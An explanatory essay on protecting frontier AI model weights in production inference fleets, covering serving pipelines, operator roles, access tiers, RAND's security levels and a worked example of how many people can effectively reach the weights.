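# Production inference fleets and operator access to model weights

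## How a frontier model is served and who keeps it running

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models and sell access to them over the internet. When a customer sends a question or task, computers in a data centre run the model and return an answer. This process is called inference. The computers, called inference hosts, are servers with accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors that do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel. All the hosts that serve one company's models form its fleet. The fleet runs day and night, and people repair and update it around the clock. The hosts must hold the model in usable form, so someone with access to them could steal it.

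A thief would want a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well, because whoever has them can run the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) puts the count for the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion. During training, engineers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, often with the extra state needed to resume. For customers, they prepare a separate serving copy and load it on the inference hosts. Only the people and machines that work on training and research need the checkpoints, while the serving copy has to be wherever customers' requests go.

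### Why stealing the weights differs from using the model

When a customer uses a model through its interface, the developer can refuse or log requests, limit each account's use, or close the account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer has none of these controls.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, argues for guarding weights above all else because training a model costs far more than running it. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations. RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the thief might infer the architecture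 from the weights themselves. These prices are two years old, but the argument holds as long as the gap between them is large. A developer also cannot recall a leaked model. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently.

Attackers can also exploit the interface. RAND lists distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers, among the ways to attack a model. But distillation requires many queries through the developer's own systems, where the developer can count, slow or block them.

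### One request, from the user to the accelerators

Developers seldom describe their serving systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an exception. It explains three faults that degraded some of the Claude models' answers in August and September of that year, and it gives a fair picture of the path a request takes.

The request arrives through Anthropic's own interface or through a cloud platform, either Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. A router then sends it to a pool of servers. At the time, Anthropic kept separate pools for ordinary requests and very long ones, and its routing was "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the server that had answered before. Software on the host turns the text into tokens and passes them to the accelerator chips. A single chip cannot hold a model of this size, so Anthropic divides each model among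 tens of chips or more. Each chip multiplies the numbers it receives by its share of the weights and passes on the result. At the end of each pass through the model, the system has a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The answer reaches the user one token at a time.

To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose a model has one trillion weights of one byte each, so one copy takes up one terabyte. If each accelerator has 100 gigabytes of memory available for weights, ten accelerators can hold one copy. A fleet with 500 such groups holds 500 complete copies in memory at once, not counting copies stored elsewhere.

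All of those copies are in plaintext (unencrypted). A company can encrypt the weights on disk and on the network, but the processor needs the actual values to multiply with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, and judged it too immature for inference at this scale and speed. So the host obtains a key and decrypts the weights, which stay readable in memory for as long as it serves the model. Hardware enclaves, processor-protected areas whose memory the host's own administrators cannot read, reduce the number of people who could read the weights, but the weights inside them are still in plaintext.

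A checkpoint that nobody is using can stay encrypted on a network that almost nobody can reach. Even RAND's strictest recommendations, however, keep weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use". RAND said that serving a model to customers at that level of protection would need further research and development.

### The people who keep the fleet running

An operator is a person or software agent with rights to keep the fleet running. Job titles and the division of labour vary between companies, and small teams combine several of the jobs below.

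Site-reliability engineers look after the service as a whole. They monitor response times, error rates and spare capacity, shift traffic between groups of hosts, automate manual repairs, and write up failures. They share on-call duty with other engineers, responding to alerts day and night and fixing what cannot wait until morning. Small changes can have large effects. On 29 August 2025, a routine adjustment to Anthropic's load balancing increased the number of requests sent to the wrong pool of hosts. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model were misrouted. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, but it took until 18 September to reach every platform on which Anthropic sells the model.

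Performance engineers make the model run faster on the company's chips. They measure which steps take the most time, rewrite numerical code and test whether less precise arithmetic still gives good answers. Theirs is the software job closest to the weights, because their code runs in the program that does the model's multiplications. One of the three faults at Anthropic came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers debugging such a fault want to work on the real system with the real model loaded.

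Release engineers package new models and new versions of the serving software and deploy them to the hosts. They start with a small "canary" group, monitor it, then widen the release, and they roll it back if something goes wrong. For example, Anthropic rolled back changes on 2, 4 and 12 September 2025. A release engineer may never log in to a host, but the release system can install new software on every host.

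Hardware technicians work in the data centre. They replace failed accelerators, bad cables and worn-out drives, and install new racks. They need physical access and tools more than login credentials.

Where a developer rents its machines, the last group works for the compute provider, the company that owns them. These employees maintain the buildings, update the software that runs beneath the customer's own, and answer support requests. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as on Nvidia's. In an April 2026 statement that Fortune (2026) carried, it called computing power "a constraint across the entire industry" and said that an expanded partnership with Amazon and Google would bring significant new capacity within months. Such expansions tend to add machines that other companies' employees look after. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that provider staff who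 cannot log in to a customer's machines may still have access to the control plane, the administrative interfaces through which they can shut services down, duplicate them or change their security settings.

Some operators are programs. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture*, a guide for corporate IT departments, describes account holders that include AI agents acting on their own under dedicated identities.

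Hardly anyone on this list needs to read the weights to do the job. RAND similarly observed that most uses of weights do not require flexible access to the full file. Operators need a working machine, and permission to repair one usually includes permission to inspect its memory. Removing that permission makes faults harder to diagnose. Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, and the company said this kept them from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the 2025 faults. Those controls protect customers' text, not weights, but an engineer without access to a host's memory would face the same difficulty.

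### Access tiers and the rule behind them

Companies faced a version of this problem long before they had AI models to protect, and they usually handle it by sorting systems and accounts into access tiers. Each tier groups everything whose compromise would do about the same damage. Microsoft's older scheme for corporate networks had three tiers, and the top one, tier 0, held the systems that decide who may log in to what. Its current guidance instead uses a control plane that enforces access decisions, a management plane from which staff configure and run systems, and a plane for business data and applications.

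Tiers are useful because whoever controls a system effectively holds whatever the system holds. For example, a company might let only two people in the finance department open its payroll application. The IT administrator has no payroll account, but an administrator with Microsoft's Global Administrator role can reset a finance employee's password, or change the list of people the application admits, and then read every salary in the company. The payroll data are therefore only as safe as the administrator's account, and if the administrator also reads email on the laptop used for this work, only as safe as the laptop. For this reason, Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* requires that no one be able to control a higher plane from a lower one, whether by an attack or by "abuse of legitimate processes".

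By this rule, anyone with full administrative rights on an inference host effectively holds the weights in its memory, even if the storage system that keeps the checkpoints has no record of that person's account. The same is true of anyone who can install software on the host through the release system or change that system's list of approvers. A count of the people with access to the weights has to include everyone with this direct or indirect control, and it will usually be higher than the number of names on the weight store's access list.

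Tiers determine what an account can reach, and a separate choice determines for how long. An account with standing access holds its rights all the time. With just-in-time access, an engineer requests rights for one task and loses them after a short period. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 engineers have standing access to hosts. A week has 168 hours, so a stolen login would open a host for 6,720 account-hours a week. If the week's repairs consist of 30 two-hour tasks, just-in-time access cuts that figure to 60. This helps much more against outsiders who steal credentials than against an engineer who waits for an approved task and misuses the access. The system that grants the rights then belongs in the top tier, because whoever controls it can grant them to anyone.

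### RAND's five security levels

How far a company should take such measures depends on which attackers it expects. *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the scale the field now uses, security levels SL1 to SL5. RAND defined each level by a class of attacker, and described each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research know-how, reuses these definitions.

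| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and wholly untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
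| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, mostly states | 100 people in various professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. RAND warned that SL2 leaves them out although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a company's claim to meet SL2 does not cover the risk from its own on-call engineers. SL3 covers both ten skilled outsiders with no access and one employee with a good deal of it, which RAND grouped together because defending against either takes a comparable investment. Above SL3 the two threats merge, because RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. At SL4,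 a dishonest operator may therefore have the backing of an intelligence service. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year.

The attacker classes are fairly precise, but which defences would stop each class is a matter of judgement, and RAND's lists of measures come largely from interviews with about thirty specialists. The specialists agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed more at each higher level. At the top, some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a first-rank state. They also disagreed about how many people may have access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, and others called so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Round-the-clock service makes the low tens hard to reach. If six specialities each need eight people to share the on-call duty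 (again, invented numbers), the fleet has 48 operators, not counting technicians.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the AI companies, wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published a first draft of requirements, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft assumes the same attacker as RAND and adds five "sensitivity levels" for staff, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for people whose work brings them nearer to protected models. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough for SL5 without government help.

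## Finding every serving copy and everyone who can reach it

A company needs to know where its weights are before it can decide who may reach them, so it starts with an inventory of every copy and of every person or program able to read one. RAND asks for part of this as early as SL2. At that level, RAND accepts that untracked copies may exist inside the company's network, but every copy must meet the level's security requirements. The company should either prevent copies that don't or regularly search its network for them. RAND also asks it to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on that. A separate RAND catalogue of controls for model weights adds a central inventory of the models in production. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to cover model weights and configuration settings in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence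 Systems COSIS*, but in October 2026 the project's page listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive systems.

### The path of a serving copy

Developers do not publish this path in full, and its details differ between companies. The steps below are common practice in large serving systems.

Serving copies of the weights come from files in checkpoint storage. The storage service encrypts the files on its disks, and a separate key service holds the key and logs its use. The storage service usually decrypts a file automatically for any account with permission to read it, so the encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk but not if someone takes over an authorised account. The training programs and a short list of researchers can read the files. Administrators of the storage and key services can generally add themselves to that list.

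Next, a program converts the checkpoint to a serving format. It drops the state that only training needs, often stores the numbers at lower precision, and splits them to suit the accelerators. It has to decrypt the weights first, so they sit in plaintext in its memory and sometimes in temporary files on disk. The performance or release engineers who run the job can read them there, as can anyone who can change its code. Each type of accelerator tends to need its own version, so a developer that serves on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, as Anthropic does, probably has at least three serving copies of each model before any host has loaded one.

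The release system looks up what to install in a model registry, a catalogue that lists each version of a model, the location of its files and whether someone has approved it for release. Some registries also store the files, encrypted in the same way as the checkpoints. Many employees can usually read the entries, which does little harm if they contain only names and locations. Permission to change an entry is far more sensitive, because the hosts load whatever files the entry points to.

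From there the files go to regional buckets. A bucket is a named container in a cloud storage service, with its own access list and often its own key. Companies keep one near each group of hosts because a large model takes a long time to load from far away. In a hypothetical fleet of 2,000 hosts that each need a full copy of a one-terabyte model, sending every copy from one place over a one-terabit-per-second link would take almost four and a half hours, which is too long during an outage. The bucket's access list may contain only a service account, which is an identity for programs rather than people. All the hosts in the region share this account, and the key service decrypts the files for it.

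Outsiders can only guess how many regions hold a copy. A cloud platform can accept a request in one region and process it in another, so a list of regions where a model is offered does not settle where the copies are. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* may be right that the weights go to a large number of Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, but it infers this from the regions in which Amazon and Google offer Claude and from Claude's launch on Microsoft's platform.

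When a host starts, it downloads the model's weight files and usually keeps them on its own disk so it doesn't have to download them again after a restart. If disk encryption is on, the operating system holds the key while the machine is running and decrypts the files for any program with permission to open them. Root, the account with full administrative rights, can open all of them.

The serving program then reads the files into the host's ordinary memory and copies them to the accelerators. The weights are unencrypted in both places, so anyone who can read the memory needs no key. Without a hardware enclave, a root user can inspect host memory with standard debugging tools and can usually access accelerator memory through the software that manages the chips. Other programs on the machine may also be a risk. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors that researchers revealed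 in January 2024. It let a malicious program extract private data from accelerator memory, possibly including weights.

Copies of the weights also remain after the work that needed them is finished. When a program crashes, the operating system may save the contents of its memory to a file called a memory dump, and a crash-reporting system may collect these files centrally. Unless the company disables dumps on inference hosts or removes the weights from them, a developer with no login to any host could open a dump that contains weights. Release engineers set up small test deployments with looser rules and sometimes leave them running. Retired hosts leave the building with cached weights on their drives. Companies also keep some old copies deliberately. A company that wants to be able to roll back a model has to keep the old one within reach, and Anthropic could roll back changes in September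 2025 only because it still had the earlier versions. RAND's catalogue also recommends that developers back up weights regularly, and each backup is another copy to list.

### Routes around the main defences

RAND sorted 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories. Most of the leftovers above belong in "Bypassing Primary Security System Altogether", which covers routes that the security team does not have in mind. The specialists RAND consulted disagreed relatively little about how feasible these routes are, but widely about physical break-ins and espionage.

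A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a poorly protected extra copy can undermine good security elsewhere. Someone may have made a copy on purpose, such as a backup or a research team's local copy, that the security team doesn't know about or doesn't protect properly. Other copies are left behind by accident, such as old training checkpoints or a "temporary" copy that a researcher forgot. RAND's examples include Uber, which kept backups of user data in a less secure environment outside production, where attackers found them. A forgotten test deployment of a frontier model would put its developer in the same position.

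Configuration errors can open a well-protected copy to the wrong people. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public because an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, covered more data than its maker intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations containing passwords and keys that could have opened other systems. RAND also cites a public record of more than 20,000 data breaches in the United States, and in more than 11% of them the organisation had accidentally disclosed the information itself. RAND's examples of these mistakes involve personal records and company files, not weights. They show that capable organisations make such mistakes, but not how often AI developers do.

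RAND is also concerned about less guarded ways in, such as an old login method, a password-reset procedure, or an administrative interface that receives less scrutiny than the one customers use. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left Kubernetes administration consoles open to the internet without a password. Kubernetes is software for running programs across large groups of servers, and whoever controls its console can decide what runs on them, which in an inference fleet amounts to control of every host.

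A company may not discover an unauthorized route to its models by itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 case in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's API. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip in April led Anthropic to it, and the company then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors could only send requests to the models and took no weights.

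### Emergency rights

Break-glass access is designed to let a few people bypass the normal approvals in an emergency, and it leaves a record. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, individuals in operations or legal departments, or in law enforcement, may hold this access, in some cases to all the relevant encryption keys. RAND was particularly concerned because it bypasses many defences at once and some of the departments have little technical experience, which makes them easier to attack.

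A serving fleet needs emergency access rights more than an archive does, because customers notice within seconds if the approval system fails, and someone has to be able to repair it. RAND describes adversaries who deliberately disrupt an important service, expecting staff to drop some defences to restore it. An inventory should therefore list every emergency account with its holders, the systems it opens and the date it was last used.

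At SL5, RAND would allow no way to recover lost keys, so a company that loses a key loses the data. This rule is easier to accept for serving copies than for checkpoints, because a company that loses the key to a serving copy suffers an outage but can convert the checkpoint again. If it loses the key to its only checkpoint, it loses the money it spent on training. At SL5, RAND would also bar engineers from connecting outside devices to an isolated network, even to debug a critical production fault.

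### Nominal and effective access

The access list on a bucket records nominal access, meaning the accounts with explicit permission to read the files. Access tiers are based on effective access, which a person has if any combination of their rights would let them obtain the weights, whether or not they know it.

Public statements about access to model weights tend to give little detail. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, as reported in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That statement, now three years old, covers which companies had copies but not how many people at either company could read one.

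A security team can find effective access by working backwards from the weights. It lists every account and machine that can read one location, then adds whoever can log in to each one, change its software, reset its password or grant its rights. It repeats this for each addition until a round adds no new names. For a regional bucket, the list starts with one service account and no people. The team then adds the hosts that use that account, then the engineers with root on those hosts and the release engineers who install their software, and then the administrators who decide who belongs to either group.

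RAND's definition of a sensitive interaction covers direct access to the weights, any code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. From SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code. It warns that a feature for forcing a change through, or direct access to the underlying files, can defeat this rule. An inventory should therefore record whether one person can use each route to the weights alone. A release engineer who can skip approval could install malicious code alone, whereas if approval is enforced, that would take two people acting together or someone who has taken over two accounts.

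### A worked example: eight people or 68

A hypothetical company has authorised eight people to access its checkpoint storage. It serves the model from 2,000 hosts, and 60 on-call engineers, none of them among the eight, have root on every host. The table shows each role's access to the places that hold the weights.

| Role | People | Checkpoint storage | Regional buckets | Disk and memory of the hosts |
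|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint group | 8 | On the access list | No access | No login |
| On-call engineers | 60 | No access | Not on the list, but root on a host can use its service account | Root on all 2,000 |
| Release engineers | 12, all among the 60 | No access | Not on the list, but can change the software that reads the files | Root, and can install software on every host |
| Compute provider's staff | Unknown to the developer | None, if the developer owns the storage | Depends on the provider's controls | Physical access, possibly more |

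At least 68 people can reach the weights, not eight. The true number is higher because this count excludes the provider's staff, for whom the developer has no figure, and the administrators of the login, storage and key systems, who could give themselves any of the rights in the table.

An ordinary access review would still report eight people, because the storage service lists eight names with permission to read the checkpoints. Checking the regional buckets would add only one service account, which looks like good practice because no person is listed. Both lists are correct, but nobody has combined them with the login group for production servers, which contains the 60 engineers. Another team maintains that group, and it isn't labeled as giving access to weights.

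Companies often identify a file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. RAND's catalogue recommends hashes for checking that nobody has tampered with the weights. Converting a checkpoint to a serving format changes its contents, so a search for the original checkpoint's hash finds none of the 2,000 copies on the hosts. To find them by hash, the company has to record the hash of every converted version when the conversion program creates it.

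RAND expects even an SL1 company to log which account accessed the weights and when. In this company, the bucket's log records a download by the service account each time a host restarts, but it doesn't record an engineer opening the copy on a host's disk or inspecting the host's memory. Only logging on the host itself would record that, and someone with root access may be able to turn it off.

To see how much the difference could matter, suppose that each person's account has a 1% chance of falling into an attacker's hands in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 8% for eight accounts and about 50% for 68. These figures are only illustrative. A stolen account does not always lead to stolen weights, and one attack on a shared login system could expose everyone at once. But the calculation shows that shrinking the checkpoint group would help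 little. Halving it to four people would be hard on the company's researchers, yet it would reduce the total only from 68 to 64 and the chance from about 50% to about 47%.

### Why serving multiplies copies and people

RAND's later study contrasts research know-how with weights, which a company can centralise on secured servers. That is a fair description of checkpoints. Under RAND's earlier recommendations for SL3, a company would keep weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. Training, research and production could each have their own copy, but employees could not make others. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, would have to approve every full copy and fix the number of copies in advance.

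RAND also suggests limits on how many people have each kind of access to the weights at SL3. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. The 60 on-call engineers in the example fit none of these groups, because their hosts have network connections and nothing restricts what they read there. Since root access on a host lets them copy the files, the fairest comparison is with the 20 people allowed to make copies. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular debugging software, fail its SL3 conditions because they give full access to the weights.

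Serving customers requires more copies and more people. If the example company released a new version every two weeks, its hosts would load 52,000 copies a year, or about 140 a day, which is too many for an executive to approve one by one. The company can instead approve the release and its list of destinations and leave the copying to a program, which fits RAND's wording about a number of copies agreed in advance. But then anyone who can edit the list can in effect make copies, and belongs among the 20.

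Serving models from many regions adds to the difficulty. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts every system that needs direct access to protected weights, including inference systems, inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated network segment that must stay within one building or site. Any transfer too large for the enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The standard's network has no external connections and supports a company's internal use of its models, so it isn't designed for a public service. If a developer applied these rules to a service running in ten regions, it would need ten enclaves and would probably have to send each new model to them by courier.

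RAND's SL4 description suggests a more practical way to count. It allows many protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights. A setup's boundary may enclose a single device or a whole data centre. On that view, a fleet with thousands of copies can still be centralised if one system builds all the hosts identically and the company controls every way into the boundary. Two thousand such hosts may be easier to account for than 30 machines that different teams set up by hand. But if 60 engineers have root inside the boundary, at least 60 people can reach the weights, however well the storage is organised.

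## Choosing an access tier for inference hosts relative to training storage

The company in the last example found that 68 people could reach its weights. Whether that is too many depends on which access tier its inference hosts belong in. Almost any security team would put training storage in the top tier, because it holds the checkpoints and few people need access to it. There are three defensible options for the hosts. The company could put them in the same tier as the storage, because they hold the same weights. It could put them in a lower tier, because it has thousands of them and can replace any one. Or it could treat them as exposed machines that someone may break into, and reserve the top tier for the systems that sign their software, deploy models to them and release their decryption keys.

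General guidance does not choose between the three options. RAND's catalogue of controls recommends encrypting deployed weights and limiting access by role and privilege, which fits all three. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, divides an AI data centre into a computing zone for both training and inference, a storage zone, an access zone where users and administrators log in, and a management zone from which administrators configure the rest. An inference host and a storage server can be in different zones and still belong to the same tier, because zones group machines by function, while tiers group them by the damage their compromise would do.

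### The same tier, because the weights are the same

The argument for putting inference hosts and training storage in a single access tier is that anyone with root on a host can get the weights, and anyone with the weights can run the model. If the company sets tiers by how much damage access could do, both belong in the same tier. A single tier is also easier to audit, since the company writes one set of rules for everything that handles plaintext weights.

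The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies the same rules to all work that needs direct access to the weights of "covered models". These are models that pass capability thresholds at which the company has decided that SL5 protection is necessary. That work is training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and all of it happens inside Weight Enclaves.

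Under the draft, code can run in a Weight Enclave only if the company has tested it, signed it and put it on a list of permitted software. The draft also bans interactive coding environments, in which an engineer types a command and sees the result at once. To debug the inference program, an engineer would have to write a diagnostic tool, get it tested and signed, and wait for someone to deploy it. Experiments that don't need the weights can run in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 network, where the draft allows code that has not been through full human review.

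Operations on the weights also need dual authorisation, meaning approval from two authorised people. At least one must be a custodian at the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels. The company enforces the rule technically, either with an approval system that requires both signatures or by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person holds all of it. NIST's commentary, which the draft reproduces, suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. It also advises care where safety may depend on an immediate response. Outages of an AI service rarely endanger anyone, but an on-call engineer working at night would still need a second authorised person to be available.

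The draft is hard to use as a model for a public fleet because its isolated network has "no publicly accessible system components". Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for a developer close to automating its own research, and they expect such a developer's best models to get more of their value from internal work than from customers. MATS, an AI safety research programme, similarly describes Thiergart's aim as SL5 for the developers' "core internal operations". Inference hosts in the draft therefore serve the company's own researchers and programs.

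It is also still a plan, and version 0.1 is a preliminary draft with significant refinement expected. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at frontier developers do not reach SL5, and on the default path they probably won't before AI systems can automate AI research. The Task Force wants American developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

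Supporters of the single tier can reply that the rules on code and approval don't depend on isolation. A company could ban interactive coding on hosts that serve the public and require two approvals for every change to them. That is right, and most of the draft's rules can apply to these hosts. But the draft also assumes that no outsider can send the machine anything, which isn't true of hosts that serve the public.

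### Why a public host is more exposed than training storage

Training storage accepts connections from a short list of known programs and people, while an inference host in a public service processes text, images and documents from anyone with an account. If a customer uses the model as an agent, the host also processes web pages that the customer has never seen. Software must decode, divide and schedule all this material before it reaches the model. A flaw in that software may let the sender run code on a machine that holds plaintext weights.

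Training has some of the same exposure, because the programs that read checkpoints also read data from the internet. The draft Standard requires the company to hold all external data in a staging area, screen it automatically, and have people review what the screen flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. But a company can at least leave a training dataset in staging for a week, whereas it must answer a customer's question within seconds, before anyone can review it.

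Researchers have found serious flaws in widely used serving software. RAND's examples include ShellTorch, a group of flaws in a server for models built with the PyTorch library, and ShadowRay, which the security company Oligo reported in March 2024 as the first known attack campaign against AI workloads. In April 2025, the developers of vLLM, an open-source program that many organisations use to serve language models, disclosed a flaw rated 10 out of 10 on the industry's severity scale. It let an attacker on the network run code on the host, but only in installations that used one optional component. In November they disclosed another, rated 8.8, through which a malformed request could crash the server and possibly run code on it. In August 2025, Nvidia fixed several flaws in its Triton Inference Server that together let someone with no login take it over, according to the security company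 Wiz, which listed model theft among the possible effects.

The 2025 flaws were discovered by researchers rather than through thefts. Large developers may also write much of their own serving software, in which case these particular flaws would not affect them. But that software has to do the same jobs, and outsiders can seldom inspect it.

RAND requires production systems to install security updates within 21 days at SL2, and critical ones within seven days at SL3. Meeting the SL3 deadline across 2,000 hosts means updating about 286 a day. An attacker who learns of a critical flaw on the first day still has up to a week in which some hosts remain vulnerable. For the top of its scale, RAND did not believe in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

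### A lower tier, because hosts are many and replaceable

People who run inference fleets tend to favour a lower tier for hosts, and their premises are true. A company has thousands of hosts and can wipe and rebuild any of them. A host holds no optimiser state (the extra numbers needed to resume training) and usually no research code. RAND's later study strengthens that last point, because research know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads and is much harder to contain than weights. A thief in the training environment might get the model, the means to train it further and part of the recipe for the next one, while a thief on a host would usually get only the model. The top tier would also mean deeper vetting, closer monitoring and slower repairs for all 60 on-call engineers.

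The most serious harm, theft of the weights, is the same for inference hosts and training storage, because either copy is enough to run the model. If an attacker damages an inference host or changes its software, the company can rebuild it and lose nothing, but rebuilding does not recover stolen weights.

The large number of hosts also increases the risk. If each of 2,000 hosts had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a break-in during a year (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 86%. Real hosts are not independent because they run identical software, so one flaw tends to expose all of them or none. The true risk therefore depends on how often such a flaw appears and how fast the company repairs it. Either way, an attacker needs to break into only one host, so the company can't treat the compromise of a single host as minor.

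The lower tier makes sense for some models. RAND suggests that a company might choose its protections according to each model's assessed risk, and might apply them by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. RAND also sees no value in securing particular copies of a model's weights once its developer has published them. Thiergart and colleagues likewise leave lower-risk models outside the Weight Enclaves. In these cases, the lower tier is justified because theft of the model would do less harm, not because of the number of hosts.

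### A split between the hosts and the systems that control them

A machine's access tier determines both who may control it and what it may control. Training storage belongs in a high tier on both counts, since only a few people may change it and other systems rely on what it provides. An inference host also needs strict limits on who can control it, because it holds weights, but it should have little control over other systems, because it reads input from strangers. Placing it in the same tier as training storage risks trusting the host too much, while placing it in a lower tier gives too many people access to it.

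Under the split, hosts take software and instructions only from systems in the top tier. They have no rights over anything else, so a host cannot read checkpoint storage, obtain the key to a model it does not serve, or change another host. The top tier contains the systems that sign host software, the release system with its model registry, the service that releases decryption keys, and the people who can edit the rules of any of these systems. This satisfies Microsoft's rule that nobody may control a higher tier from a lower one. The split requires a company to apply that rule to people as well as machines.

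The case rests on three premises. The first is that attackers will sometimes break into hosts whatever the company does, and flaws in serving software support this. The second is that a few systems determine what every host runs, which the release process makes true of almost any large fleet. The third is that engineers can keep hosts working without being able to read their memory. This one is doubtful, because Anthropic's engineers found it hard in 2025 to reproduce faults without seeing users' conversations.

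There is some precedent for separating these systems. In their paper on confidential inference, Anthropic and Pattern Labs treat the inference service, the procedure that supplies it with a model, and the environment where engineers build its protected software as separate components, and discuss the design of each. Guo and Tomlinson's management zone is also separate from the machines that do the computing. Both arrangements make the split easier to build, though neither is an access tier.

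The split by itself still leaves the weights on the exposed machine. If an attacker breaks into a host through a malformed request, the top-tier signing system does not stop them from reading the weights from memory. The split does stop them from moving on to the checkpoints, other models or the release system, but the theft of one frontier model is already a large loss. Limits on outgoing traffic and hardware enclaves are meant to prevent that loss. Without at least one of them, the split protects a company's hosts much better against its staff than against its customers.

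Anyone who takes over the signing and release systems controls all 2,000 hosts at once. This was already true before the split, when the release system sat in a lower tier and 12 engineers had standing access to it. The split protects these systems more strongly, and strong protection is more practical there than on the hosts because a signing system can be small, change rarely and never receive a customer's file.

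The most practical complaint is about speed. At SL3, RAND wants security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect, and it accepts that the delay may be significant. At SL4, it suggests that changes to the code through which programs reach the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that several people have time to notice and block a malicious one. A day is a long time in an outage, but going back to an earlier signed version need not count as a change, and many urgent repairs are made that way. Anthropic's fix for its misrouted requests in September 2025 took two weeks to reach every platform, so a one-day review would have lengthened the rollout only slightly.

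### What RAND asks of hosts at SL3, SL4 and SL5

RAND's benchmarks predate most of this argument and don't use access tiers. Their requirements for machines that run the model roughly correspond to split tiers at SL3 and move towards a single tier at SL5.

At SL3, RAND would bar even authorised staff from reading the weights directly and let them reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. For production, that means an interface that accepts text and returns only the model's output tokens or their scores. RAND warns that an interface that looks narrow may still leak the weights. An engineer can call a function that returns one weight at a time until it has returned them all. A function that runs the model against any measure of error the engineer chooses can also leak the weights. The company's performance engineers use tools of roughly this kind, so a security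 team would have to examine each one before it ran on a host.

Under SL3, the machines that store weights also may not share hardware with less secure applications or other organisations, as they would on an ordinary cloud service. No third-party service may have access to the weights, and nobody may have permanent access. The company must also keep a protected reference copy of all security-relevant software and frequently compare the running copies with it, which is easier if all the hosts are identical. Code that touches the weights should use as little outside software as possible, which is difficult for a fleet built on large open-source libraries.

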